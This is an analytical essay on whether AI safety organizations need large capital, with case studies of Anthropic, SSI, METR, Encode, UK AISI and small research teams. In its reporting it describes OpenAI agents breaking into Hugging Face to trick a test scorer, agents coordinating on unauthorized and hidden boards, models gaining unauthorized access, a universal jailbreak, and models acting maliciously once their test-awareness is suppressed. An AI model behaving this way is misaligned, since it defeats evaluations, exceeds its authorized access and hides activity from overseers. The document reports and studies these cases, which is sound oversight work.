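It is much harder to show that a supplier has used this position to weaken safety work. One critic claims that Anthropic lobbied hard against a clause in SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, that would have made computing providers check who their customers were. The critic argues that the clause mattered little to Anthropic but did matter to Amazon. The case for Amazon's influence rests largely on who stood to gain, and Anthropic might have opposed the clause for its own reasons.

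In a better documented case, by contrast, a company Anthropic depended on apparently contributed to a stricter safety outcome than Anthropic wanted, whatever that company's motives were. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) notes that the report of the flaw seems to have come from Amazon, which was an investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier and competitor. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor, but it switched both models off for all customers and, according to Hindustan Times, restored them in early July after reworking the safeguards.

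Defenders can also point out that the dependence is mutual. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, and would damage their own investment if they denied it computing power. Having several suppliers also helps, and long contracts make it harder for a supplier to cut the company off.

But long contracts also bind the buyer. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it could not cancel, about twelve times its revenue that year. The monthly bill from SpaceXAI at full capacity equals about 80 percent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue has grown since, and some agreements depend on conditions that may not be met. But a company with bills of this size has to keep selling during a pause, even if its suppliers have no opinion about safety.

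### Staff wealth and hiring

Developers pay their staff partly in company stock, so delaying a release may reduce the savings of the engineer who recommends it. Unlike pressure from investors, this affects the people who run the safety tests and write the reports, long before a question reaches the board.

Some employees plan to give most of their shares away, which removes the wish to get rich, but they still have an interest in a high share price. An employee who expects to spend the money on malaria treatment or safety research could find it even easier to justify protecting the price, since other people would benefit.

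The companies answer that staff who joined for the mission restrain their managers. A developer's main asset is its staff, who could easily find work elsewhere, so managers have to take their objections seriously. According to one of Anthropic's harshest critics, the company's leaders first argued internally against regulation by individual states, then softened their opposition to SB 1047 after employees pushed back. The critic thinks the change was partly for show, but it suggests that staff had some influence on the company's decisions.

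Employees can also resign and speak out, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Coxon argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first. Such a resignation informs the public but removes a worried person from the company. If the most worried employees leave and the least worried stay, staff will restrain the company less over time, even if no one changes their mind.

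Hiring can also erode safety work. A growing business needs people to sell and maintain its products, and many of them will join for ordinary career reasons. Critics add that even the recruits who care about safety are a selected group, because people who think nobody should build frontier models don't apply. Those who join then learn about AI safety mainly from their colleagues. One critic says this feels to them like learning from the inside, but an outsider might think their views are narrowing.

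The critics' account is compatible with Amodei's story of candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices. A company could recruit people who are unusually careful about how to build AI, but almost nobody who would conclude that the company should stop. Its staff would then be good at catching sloppy testing but unlikely to challenge the decision to train the next model.

### Damaging findings and convenient conclusions

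A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model has reasons to keep quiet about it. Customers may leave, regulators may start asking questions, and lawyers may later use the finding as proof that the company knew. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards and citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Whatever its merits, a suit like this gives any developer's lawyers a reason to ask researchers to write less down.

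Former employees could report what the company doesn't, unless it has paid them to stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had departing staff sign agreements not to criticize them, and both backed away from the practice after it became public in 2024.

The companies can reply that they publish many embarrassing findings. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its models had visited US government websites without authorization during testing, and Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. These disclosures count against the claim that commercial developers hide everything, but outsiders can't tell what proportion of damaging findings the companies publish because they can't count the unpublished ones. The timing of disclosure also matters, and Australia's prime minister criticized OpenAI for being slow to report an intrusion into a public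 health portal.

Dependence may also affect what people conclude. Thompson, who is sympathetic to cynics about Anthropic's statements, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively. If Anthropic is the careful developer, almost anything that helps it win also seems to help safety. Its managers can then sincerely regard raising money, releasing a model or resisting a government order as part of the mission.

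Critics in effective altruism trace this pattern to the founders' time at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao, after OpenAI warned about the dangers of its GPT-2 model, Amodei argued that it should scale up language models as fast as possible and delay releasing them. One critic lists several reasons people gave at the time for calling this scaling responsible, including that getting ahead would leave time to make models safe and that somebody else would soon build them anyway.

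That history is suggestive, but commercial dependence may not be the cause. Amodei reached his conclusion when OpenAI had hardly any customers, although it was negotiating with Microsoft about a large investment. He may have been drawn to scaling because he thought it would work, and it did. If people reason this way without commercial pressure, removing that pressure won't stop them.

Another, simpler reply is that a convenient belief can be true. Showing that Anthropic profits from its view of the race doesn't refute that view, just as showing that alarm helps an advocacy group raise money doesn't refute its warnings. The incentive is a reason to check the argument more carefully.

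As a check, some critics want employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, and want the company to say what evidence would make it call for a halt. This would help, because people who have committed to a threshold will find it harder to move it unnoticed. One critic argues that captured insiders would say they would never need to act against the company because its leaders mean well. People in a well-run company would say the same, so the answer can't distinguish between the two. Actions that lose the company money are better evidence. According to its filing, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand was growing fast, although it is unclear how much revenue the delay cost.

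### Safe Superintelligence as a test

One company has tried to take investors' money without becoming commercially dependent in other ways. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. SSI promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. It also promised no distraction from product cycles and claimed that its business model insulated its work from short-term commercial pressures. Hetzner (2024), writing in Fortune, pointed out that the founders hadn't explained how they would pay the bills or give their investors a return.

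Investors didn't seem to mind that SSI had no customers. According to figures from The Economist, cited by Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, SSI raised $1 billion within four months and $8 billion in total by October 2026, including $5 billion from Nvidia. So a famous founder can raise billions this way, at least in a boom. SSI is one of 29 new research companies that had together raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 percent of them had released anything commercial.

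Resource dependence theory implies that a company without customers should face pressure from its investors and suppliers instead, and there are signs of this at SSI. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested only after SSI gave it rare access to research that SSI keeps secret from nearly everyone. Nvidia is now both an investor and a chip supplier, as is Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose chips SSI had been using before Nvidia invested. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, observers believed in August 2026 that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, but no investor has confirmed this.

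The same article quoted investor Gavin Baker as saying SSI would launch its first language model within days. No release seems to have followed. A few weeks before that article, Exame had described the company as promising not to launch anything in the short term. If SSI starts selling models, it will have departed from its founding plan, which by i-SCOOP's reading excludes intermediate releases to bring in revenue.

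i-SCOOP reports that Meta tried to buy SSI and failed. Meta did hire away one of the founders, Daniel Gross. Founders who cared only about money might well have sold the company.

So far, the SSI case supports the theory of dependence better than the claim that dependence erodes safety work. SSI's funders have obtained information that the public doesn't have, and may be asking for a product. But there is no public evidence that its safety work has suffered, because SSI has shown the public almost nothing of its work. Exame notes that it had given no public demonstration in two years. This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether SSI has drifted from its mission or advanced it.

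SSI may not be able to stay as it is for much longer. It plans to increase its computing capacity tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. All the money it has raised so far is less than Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026. Without revenue, a company with those ambitions has to go back to investors, who will have more bargaining power each time if it has no results to show them.

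### An illustration: how much drift is too much

Suppose that critics are right that capital makes an organization choose safety less often. It could still do more good than a small organization that never compromises, because its choices matter more. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off. Let a hard decision be one where safety conflicts with money, and let

net effect = influence × (share of hard decisions taken for safety − share taken against it).

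| Organization | Influence | Share for safety | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and independent | 1 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Large and commercial | 10 | 60% | 2.0 |
| Large, at break-even | 10 | 54% | 0.8 |
| Large, after more drift | 10 | 45% | −1.0 |

The large organization compromises four times as often as the small one but still does more than twice as much good. It does more good than the small one as long as it favors safety in more than 54 percent of hard decisions. Below 50 percent, it does more harm than good, and more capital adds to the harm by increasing its influence.

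The break-even point depends on how much influence the capital buys. If the capital only doubled the organization's influence, the large organization would need to choose safety 70 percent of the time to match the small one. Critics therefore can't make their case just by showing that commercial developers compromise more often than nonprofits do. Defenders need to show both that a company is influential and that it usually chooses safety when doing so is expensive.

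Among other simplifications, the model treats all hard decisions as equally important, when a single one might outweigh the rest. If an organization makes nine ordinary decisions in favor of safety and one against it, and that one matters as much as ten ordinary ones, the net effect on safety is slightly negative. Commercial pressure is probably strongest on the decisions that matter most for safety, because they tend to involve the most money.

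The model also ignores what would have happened without the company. A large company that makes 45 percent of its hard decisions in favor of safety is harmful by the model's measure, but it might have displaced a rival at 30 percent, which would have done four times as much harm. Conversely, a company that speeds up the whole field could do harm even if it made every hard decision in favor of safety.

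An organization's influence and its likelihood of choosing safety aren't independent. Refusing money can reduce its influence, and gaining influence can mean taking on investors, customers and contracts that make the next refusal harder. An organization that expects to choose safety 60 percent of the time when it raises money may do so less often by the time it has spent the money.

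## The case for influence without large capital

The invented example above gave a small, independent organization a tenth of the influence of a large commercial one. People who favor small groups would dispute that ratio because they think money is a poor guide to influence. Company executives and legislators usually have to decide what to do about an AI model before anyone is sure how dangerous it is. They listen to people who understand the model, have no stake in the answer, and have something to tell them in time. A group can hire such people on an ordinary budget. A developer has plenty of experts too, but outsiders discount their assurances because the company profits if its models seem safe.

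One recent case suggests that independence makes people easier to believe. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI itself. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same, yet METR's report led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which probably made the finding harder to dismiss. Independence doesn't fully explain the report's effect, though, because METR had also seen internal data that the public hadn't.

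### METR's measurements and its inquiry at OpenAI

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.6 million, nearly all of it in contributions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on compute and infrastructure roughly every four hours as METR spent in all of 2024. METR has since grown, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, and equal to about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending.

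METR's best-known product is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Why donate?* reports that this length doubled about every seven months for six years, and that the result is now central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world. The measure may have spread because hours of human work mean more to a minister than a score on a programming test. But it advances METR's mission only if somebody acts on those forecasts.

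METR has a better claim to have changed what developers do, through its work on frontier safety policies. It set out the components of "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023, and by February 2025 it could list eight companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR says that it prototyped the approach and that many developers then adopted policies built on it, while GovAI stressed that many companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's. Both accounts can be true, since a nonprofit may have worked out the idea and a developer may have made it respectable by adopting it. In that case, METR needed a company with capital to go first but didn't need any capital itself.

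METR's influence is easier to trace in its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, METR published the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. At OpenAI's request, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another research group, then examined how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

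The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had never authorized, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents could already produce answers to a cybersecurity test, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The press had assumed that the agents wanted the answers, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore have left the main motive in place.

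Senators used the findings within weeks. In a September 9 letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited the inquiry, asked whether OpenAI had restricted it, and called for mandatory independent audits. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was due to brief senators privately a week later, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on September 30.

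METR's effect on OpenAI's conduct is harder to show. OpenAI improved its monitoring and its isolation of models under test, but it had investigated the incident itself and published its own report on the same day as METR's. It did later let one employee from METR and one from Redwood spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system, and they found several new vulnerabilities.

### The AI Futures Project and "AI 2027"

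The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its first major publication, "AI 2027", is a detailed scenario of how AI might match and then surpass people within a few years. The work needs little more than writers and forecasters. In a 2025 appeal for donations, the organization said it needed between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep going through the end of 2026 and make up to five job offers. It soon received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

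It has reached a very large audience for that money. The appeal lists about a million website visitors, coverage in The New York Times and some 35 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the arrival of human-level AI. The most concrete effect in the appeal is that two people said an exercise had caused them to change their career path. This effect is real but small compared with a million visitors, and neither person is identified as someone who makes decisions about AI.

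The scenario has also given people a shared way to measure AI progress. Mowshowitz compared METR's November findings with the timeline in "AI 2027" and concluded that reality was several months ahead of it. Even readers who think a dated forecast is wrong can use it this way, since they can state how far off it is. The group has since published a second scenario, "AI 2040", which, according to its fundraising page, describes what the group thinks should happen instead.

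The AI Futures Project shows that a few million dollars can shape what people argue about. It is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of mission impact, because it is unclear whether the argument changed a law or a model release.

### Encode and California's SB 53

The California Legislature's bill analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors of SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers. Encode describes itself as a youth-led advocacy organization. The analysis doesn't record what the sponsors spent, but drafting and promoting a bill takes staff and lawyers and doesn't require paying for data centers.

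Before SB 53, Encode sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework. Their draft recommended outside audits and whistleblower protections, which Encode (2025) pointed out were key provisions of the vetoed bill. By then Encode was already sponsoring SB 53, which began as a bill to protect employees who report dangers and was later expanded to include more of the experts' recommendations. The final version protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

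The sponsors made concessions to achieve this success. According to the California Legislature, late amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the result as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

Encode shares credit for the law with the senator who carried it, two other sponsors and a panel of experts, and California might well have passed something similar without Encode. But an official document records Encode's formal role, which is more than most advocacy groups can show. Some of Encode's other claims rest more on its own word, such as its claim that it was behind a provision in the 2025 defense act under which launching a nuclear weapon must always require a positive decision by the president.

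### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release and tells officials in the UK and allied countries what the models can do. It is publicly funded, and its budget is larger than most charities'. It says its grant funding for outside research alone is more than £15 million, over twice METR's total spending in 2024.

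AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the clearest of these cases in which a developer changed a product after an outside test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. The technique would let users get around the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem before launch and that other outside testers confirmed this. Six hours of skilled work therefore seems to have led OpenAI to fix a flaw in a very expensive product.

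AISI was unable to test the final version properly, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. Transformer also points out that OpenAI had no obligation to act on what AISI found. AISI's government standing probably helps it get access, since few companies want to offend a state that could regulate them, but AISI had no power to delay the release.

### A group that closed

These four groups are well known partly because they succeeded, so they make small budgets look more effective than they are on average. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation, but Congress never passed its model law. CAIP closed in 2025 after two years, and its *AI Policy Weekly #77* gave lack of funding as the reason.

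CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed for donations when the group had about a month left. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. The point is sound, though he had an obvious reason to stress it. Advocates who depend on good timing must still be employed when the opportunity comes, and a congressional office that has lost one contact will be slower to trust the next.

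A post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, acknowledges hiring mistakes but also criticizes funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and preferring to pay for research. The funders may have judged CAIP's work less promising than the alternatives. CAIP needed money for salaries, not compute. Its closure isn't evidence that safety organizations need billions of dollars, but it shows that a group can fail for lack of much less.

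Even METR has felt the lack of money, partly because AI developers bid up the salaries of the people it needs. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". METR's best-paid employee in 2024 earned about $244,000. By 2026 METR had raised much more, but Business Standard reports that Barnes was still struggling to hire enough researchers. Small groups must also protect the secrets that companies share with them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but a more serious breach would give developers a good reason to share less.

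### Studying models that other people paid for

The most obvious objection is that this influence depends on other people's capital. METR couldn't measure the time horizon of models that nobody had trained. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free model access, in effect donating the compute. On this view, small groups are like film critics, who can work cheaply only because studios spend millions.

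The objection is right that the field as a whole needs developers, since without them it would have nothing to test. But the question is whether a safety organization has to raise the capital itself. Anthropic's own case starts from the premise that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. If that is true, small groups will have models to study even if no safety organization builds one.

So far, outsiders' access to AI models has not depended on one company's goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's 2026 assessment of whether AI agents might escape control inside the companies, and OpenAI asked for the Hugging Face inquiry. A defender of Anthropic could still argue that less careful developers would build the models but keep outsiders away from them. Perhaps the other companies opened up because Anthropic did, but the defender would have to show that it influenced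 them.

A more serious problem is that the developer being examined decides how much the examiners see. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. OpenAI let the three investigators talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May.

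Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Blumenthal cites this as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The discovery is a reason not to rely on invited inquiries, since a week of data couldn't have covered weeks of posts. It also supports the case for outsiders, because the evidence was on a public website and the researchers needed neither a frontier model nor an invitation to find it.

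Anthropic also set limits on METR's November report. The company provided internal data over about 11 weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is fair even if one cares only about safety. Still, readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most, and METR would quickly lose that trust if it got one of them wrong.

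Access also depends on employees who feel free to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with such groups. Either way, other staff may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

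### From advice to decisions

An evaluator couldn't stop a release even with perfect access. Critics of small groups conclude that only the people who run frontier developers can make the decisions that matter. The reply is that governments can make them too, since a regulator can restrict a model without owning it.

A government can halt AI models without having built them. In June 2026 a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for weeks. But the case also shows that a regulator needs people who understand the models. The government apparently relied on Amazon to report a flaw, and five Democratic senators later criticized the administration's oversight as unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk as opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Without enough expertise, a government may halt the wrong models, or halt them for reasons that nobody can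 check.

Small groups can supply some of that understanding. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems. METR also works with AISI. In such arrangements, the nonprofit provides methods and relies on the government for authority.

Law can also address the problem of access by requiring developers to grant it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compares the Hugging Face inquiry to an airplane crash investigation, where the public would be furious if the manufacturer set the limits. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) uses his comparison to argue for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint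 independent experts to evaluate it.

In the United States, this reply still depends mostly on rules that do not exist yet. Federal review of frontier models before release is voluntary. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced systems, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). Congress has not passed it. SB 53 passed, but only after losing the audits that would have given outsiders a right to inspect developers. Wealthy companies also lobby over such laws, so small groups may find it hardest to win the rules that would make them less dependent.

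### Which readings of the claim survive

These cases contradict the strict reading that no organization has mission impact without large capital. AISI found a flaw that OpenAI says it then fixed, and Encode helped bring about a law that binds the largest developers. OpenAI might have found the jailbreak anyway, and other sponsors might have carried the bill. But if small groups have to rule out such possibilities to show impact, large ones do too, and Amodei's account of rivals copying Anthropic's practices would not meet that standard.

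The channel-bound reading is partly right. Groups without large capital can have influence through testing, law and public argument, although the evidence for public argument is thin. None of the four groups could have shown by example that a company can build frontier models carefully and still sell them. METR came closest by helping to design frontier safety policies that developers adopted, but such a policy has no effect until a company that trains models follows it.

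The weaker claim, that money helps, is better supported. CAIP closed for lack of an ordinary budget, and METR had to compete for researchers with companies that could pay far more. But these sums are small for an AI developer. Another $8 million would have doubled METR's spending in 2024 but made little difference to Anthropic's.

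## Whether safety research itself needs frontier-scale money

Testing a finished model or drafting a bill doesn't require a data center. Research into making models safer might, because testing a new training method means training a model with it. Anthropic argues that the most serious problems may arise only in near-human-level systems. If so, researchers who can't work on such systems will study the wrong systems. But most safety research activities cost far less than building a leading model.

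### What each kind of research requires

| Kind of research | What it requires besides staff | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and policy analysis | Very little | Nobody's |
| Experiments on open-weight models | A few GPUs (the chips that run AI models), bought or rented | Nobody's, once the model is public |
| Experiments through paid interfaces | Usage fees | The developer's, under its terms of service |
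| Work on the internals of leading models | Some computing power and the model's parameters | The developer's |
| Changes to how leading models are trained | Unfinished versions of the model and enough compute to train them | The developer's |

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable chips can run it, study its internals or train it further (*fine-tuning*). Customers can pay to send questions to a closed model and sometimes to fine-tune it, but the developer keeps the parameters.

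How much researchers can learn from open-weight models depends partly on how far these trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao et al., 2025) reports a survey in which the median project took about as long, 123 days. So by the time a team finishes studying the best closed model, open-weight models may well have caught up with it.

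A four-month lag matters more if a danger first appears in the newest models. Outsiders who rely on open weights would then start looking for it months after the developer began selling the model. The lag can also be longer than average for particular abilities.

### Two studies from Anthropic

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do some of the work of safety researchers. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was in its fellowship program, and Wen is at UC Berkeley. They chose ten familiar failures, such as deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each attempt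 could use one H200, a high-end GPU, for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results on public tests and on a test the agents never saw.

On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed one. That comparison favors the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The trained models tended to follow instructions less well, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

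Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960. Training for 150 attempts, at half an hour each, takes 75 hours of GPU time. Scoring and supervision cost extra, but a university laboratory could probably afford the total. Anyone could pay to use the model behind the agents, and the code is public. A small outside team could therefore have done this part of the study.

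No outside team could have done the last part without Anthropic's help, because it used an unfinished model that Anthropic doesn't sell. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best one brought the model to 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. That solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, which many small groups could produce.

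The other study comes from interpretability research, which investigates what happens inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether language models have something like a working memory, meaning a small set of concepts that a model can report and reason with, separate from its automatic processing.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on the way a model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, *h*, that represents the model's internal state. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in *h* would alter the final layer's list at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the answer over 1,000 sample texts:

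*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying a state *h* by *J* estimates what that state tends to lead to, and the model's output step turns the estimate into a ranked list of words. The model is disposed to output the words near the top, even if it never does. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced the model's internal concept "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the language was French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. This suggests that reporting and reasoning use the model's working memory, while routine writing mostly doesn't.

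The most important result for safety came from evaluations in which words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, a sign that the model had recognized the test. Suppressing those concepts could bring out malicious behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can miss things. It reads only concepts that fit in a single token, which is a word or a piece of one, and a harmful habit might become so automatic that it bypasses the working memory.

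Building the lens itself takes little compute. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in the same commentary that ten texts of 128 tokens each seem to be enough. He estimates that the work takes ten backward passes, which trace how the output depends on the internal state, for every number in *h*. If *h* had 5,000 numbers, that would be 50,000 passes over a total of 6.4 million tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions.

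Nanda also reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model. A small team could therefore have invented the lens, but finding out what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during an evaluation requires access to that model's parameters, which a small team would not have had.

### Studies from small outside teams

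In February 2025, researchers from small institutes and universities reported an unexpected failure that they called *emergent misalignment*. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the finding. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the same questions.

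The team also trained models on secure code, and on flawed code that the user had explicitly asked for, perhaps for teaching. Neither kind of training produced similar behavior. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the flawed code mattered more than the code itself.

Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid interface, with computing credits from OpenAI and a grant from Open Philanthropy. Any frontier developer could have done the experiment more easily, without an outside interface, but a small team published it first. One reason may be that the finding depended on noticing something odd and being curious enough to follow it up, which researchers outside those companies can also do.

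The team did benefit from working on advanced models. The effect was nearly absent in weaker OpenAI models and rose to about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. Other researchers later found it in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, so a team without access to GPT-4o could have discovered it, though that team might have dismissed a faint effect in a small model as noise.

Outsiders can build on a company's published method within months. Three months after Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, four researchers at MIT and Cornell tried to explain why it picks up some internal features and misses others, in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They show mathematically that the lens favors directions in which a small change to the model's state grows strongly and consistently. They then varied tasks for which they could calculate the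 ideal way to update beliefs, and the lens responded as the theory predicted.

Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the lens reveals a "global workspace" like the one some neuroscientists see in the brain. Their work could still help people who audit models with the lens, because it indicates what the lens is likely to miss. Anthropic could have developed the same theory. The outside team couldn't have started without Anthropic's description of the method, but that description is public.

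Small teams can also study a model's internals when its parameters are available. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked at models' internal activity before fine-tuning on a narrow task. That activity partly predicted how well aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be afterward. If the result holds up, developers might be able to spot risky training before carrying it out. This work couldn't have been done through a paid interface that returns only text.

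### The gap in computing power

Universities have far less computing power than companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. In the same year, companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models, and Epoch AI identified none from universities. The compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which is faster than any university budget grows.

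Public programs make up only a little of the difference. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives US researchers access to computing power, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 17 hours in the first half of 2026.

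The gap prevents universities from training frontier models, but it is much less of an obstacle to safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's five agents needed about five GPUs at a time for training. The typical academic in the survey had roughly that many, though few academics have chips as good as the H200.

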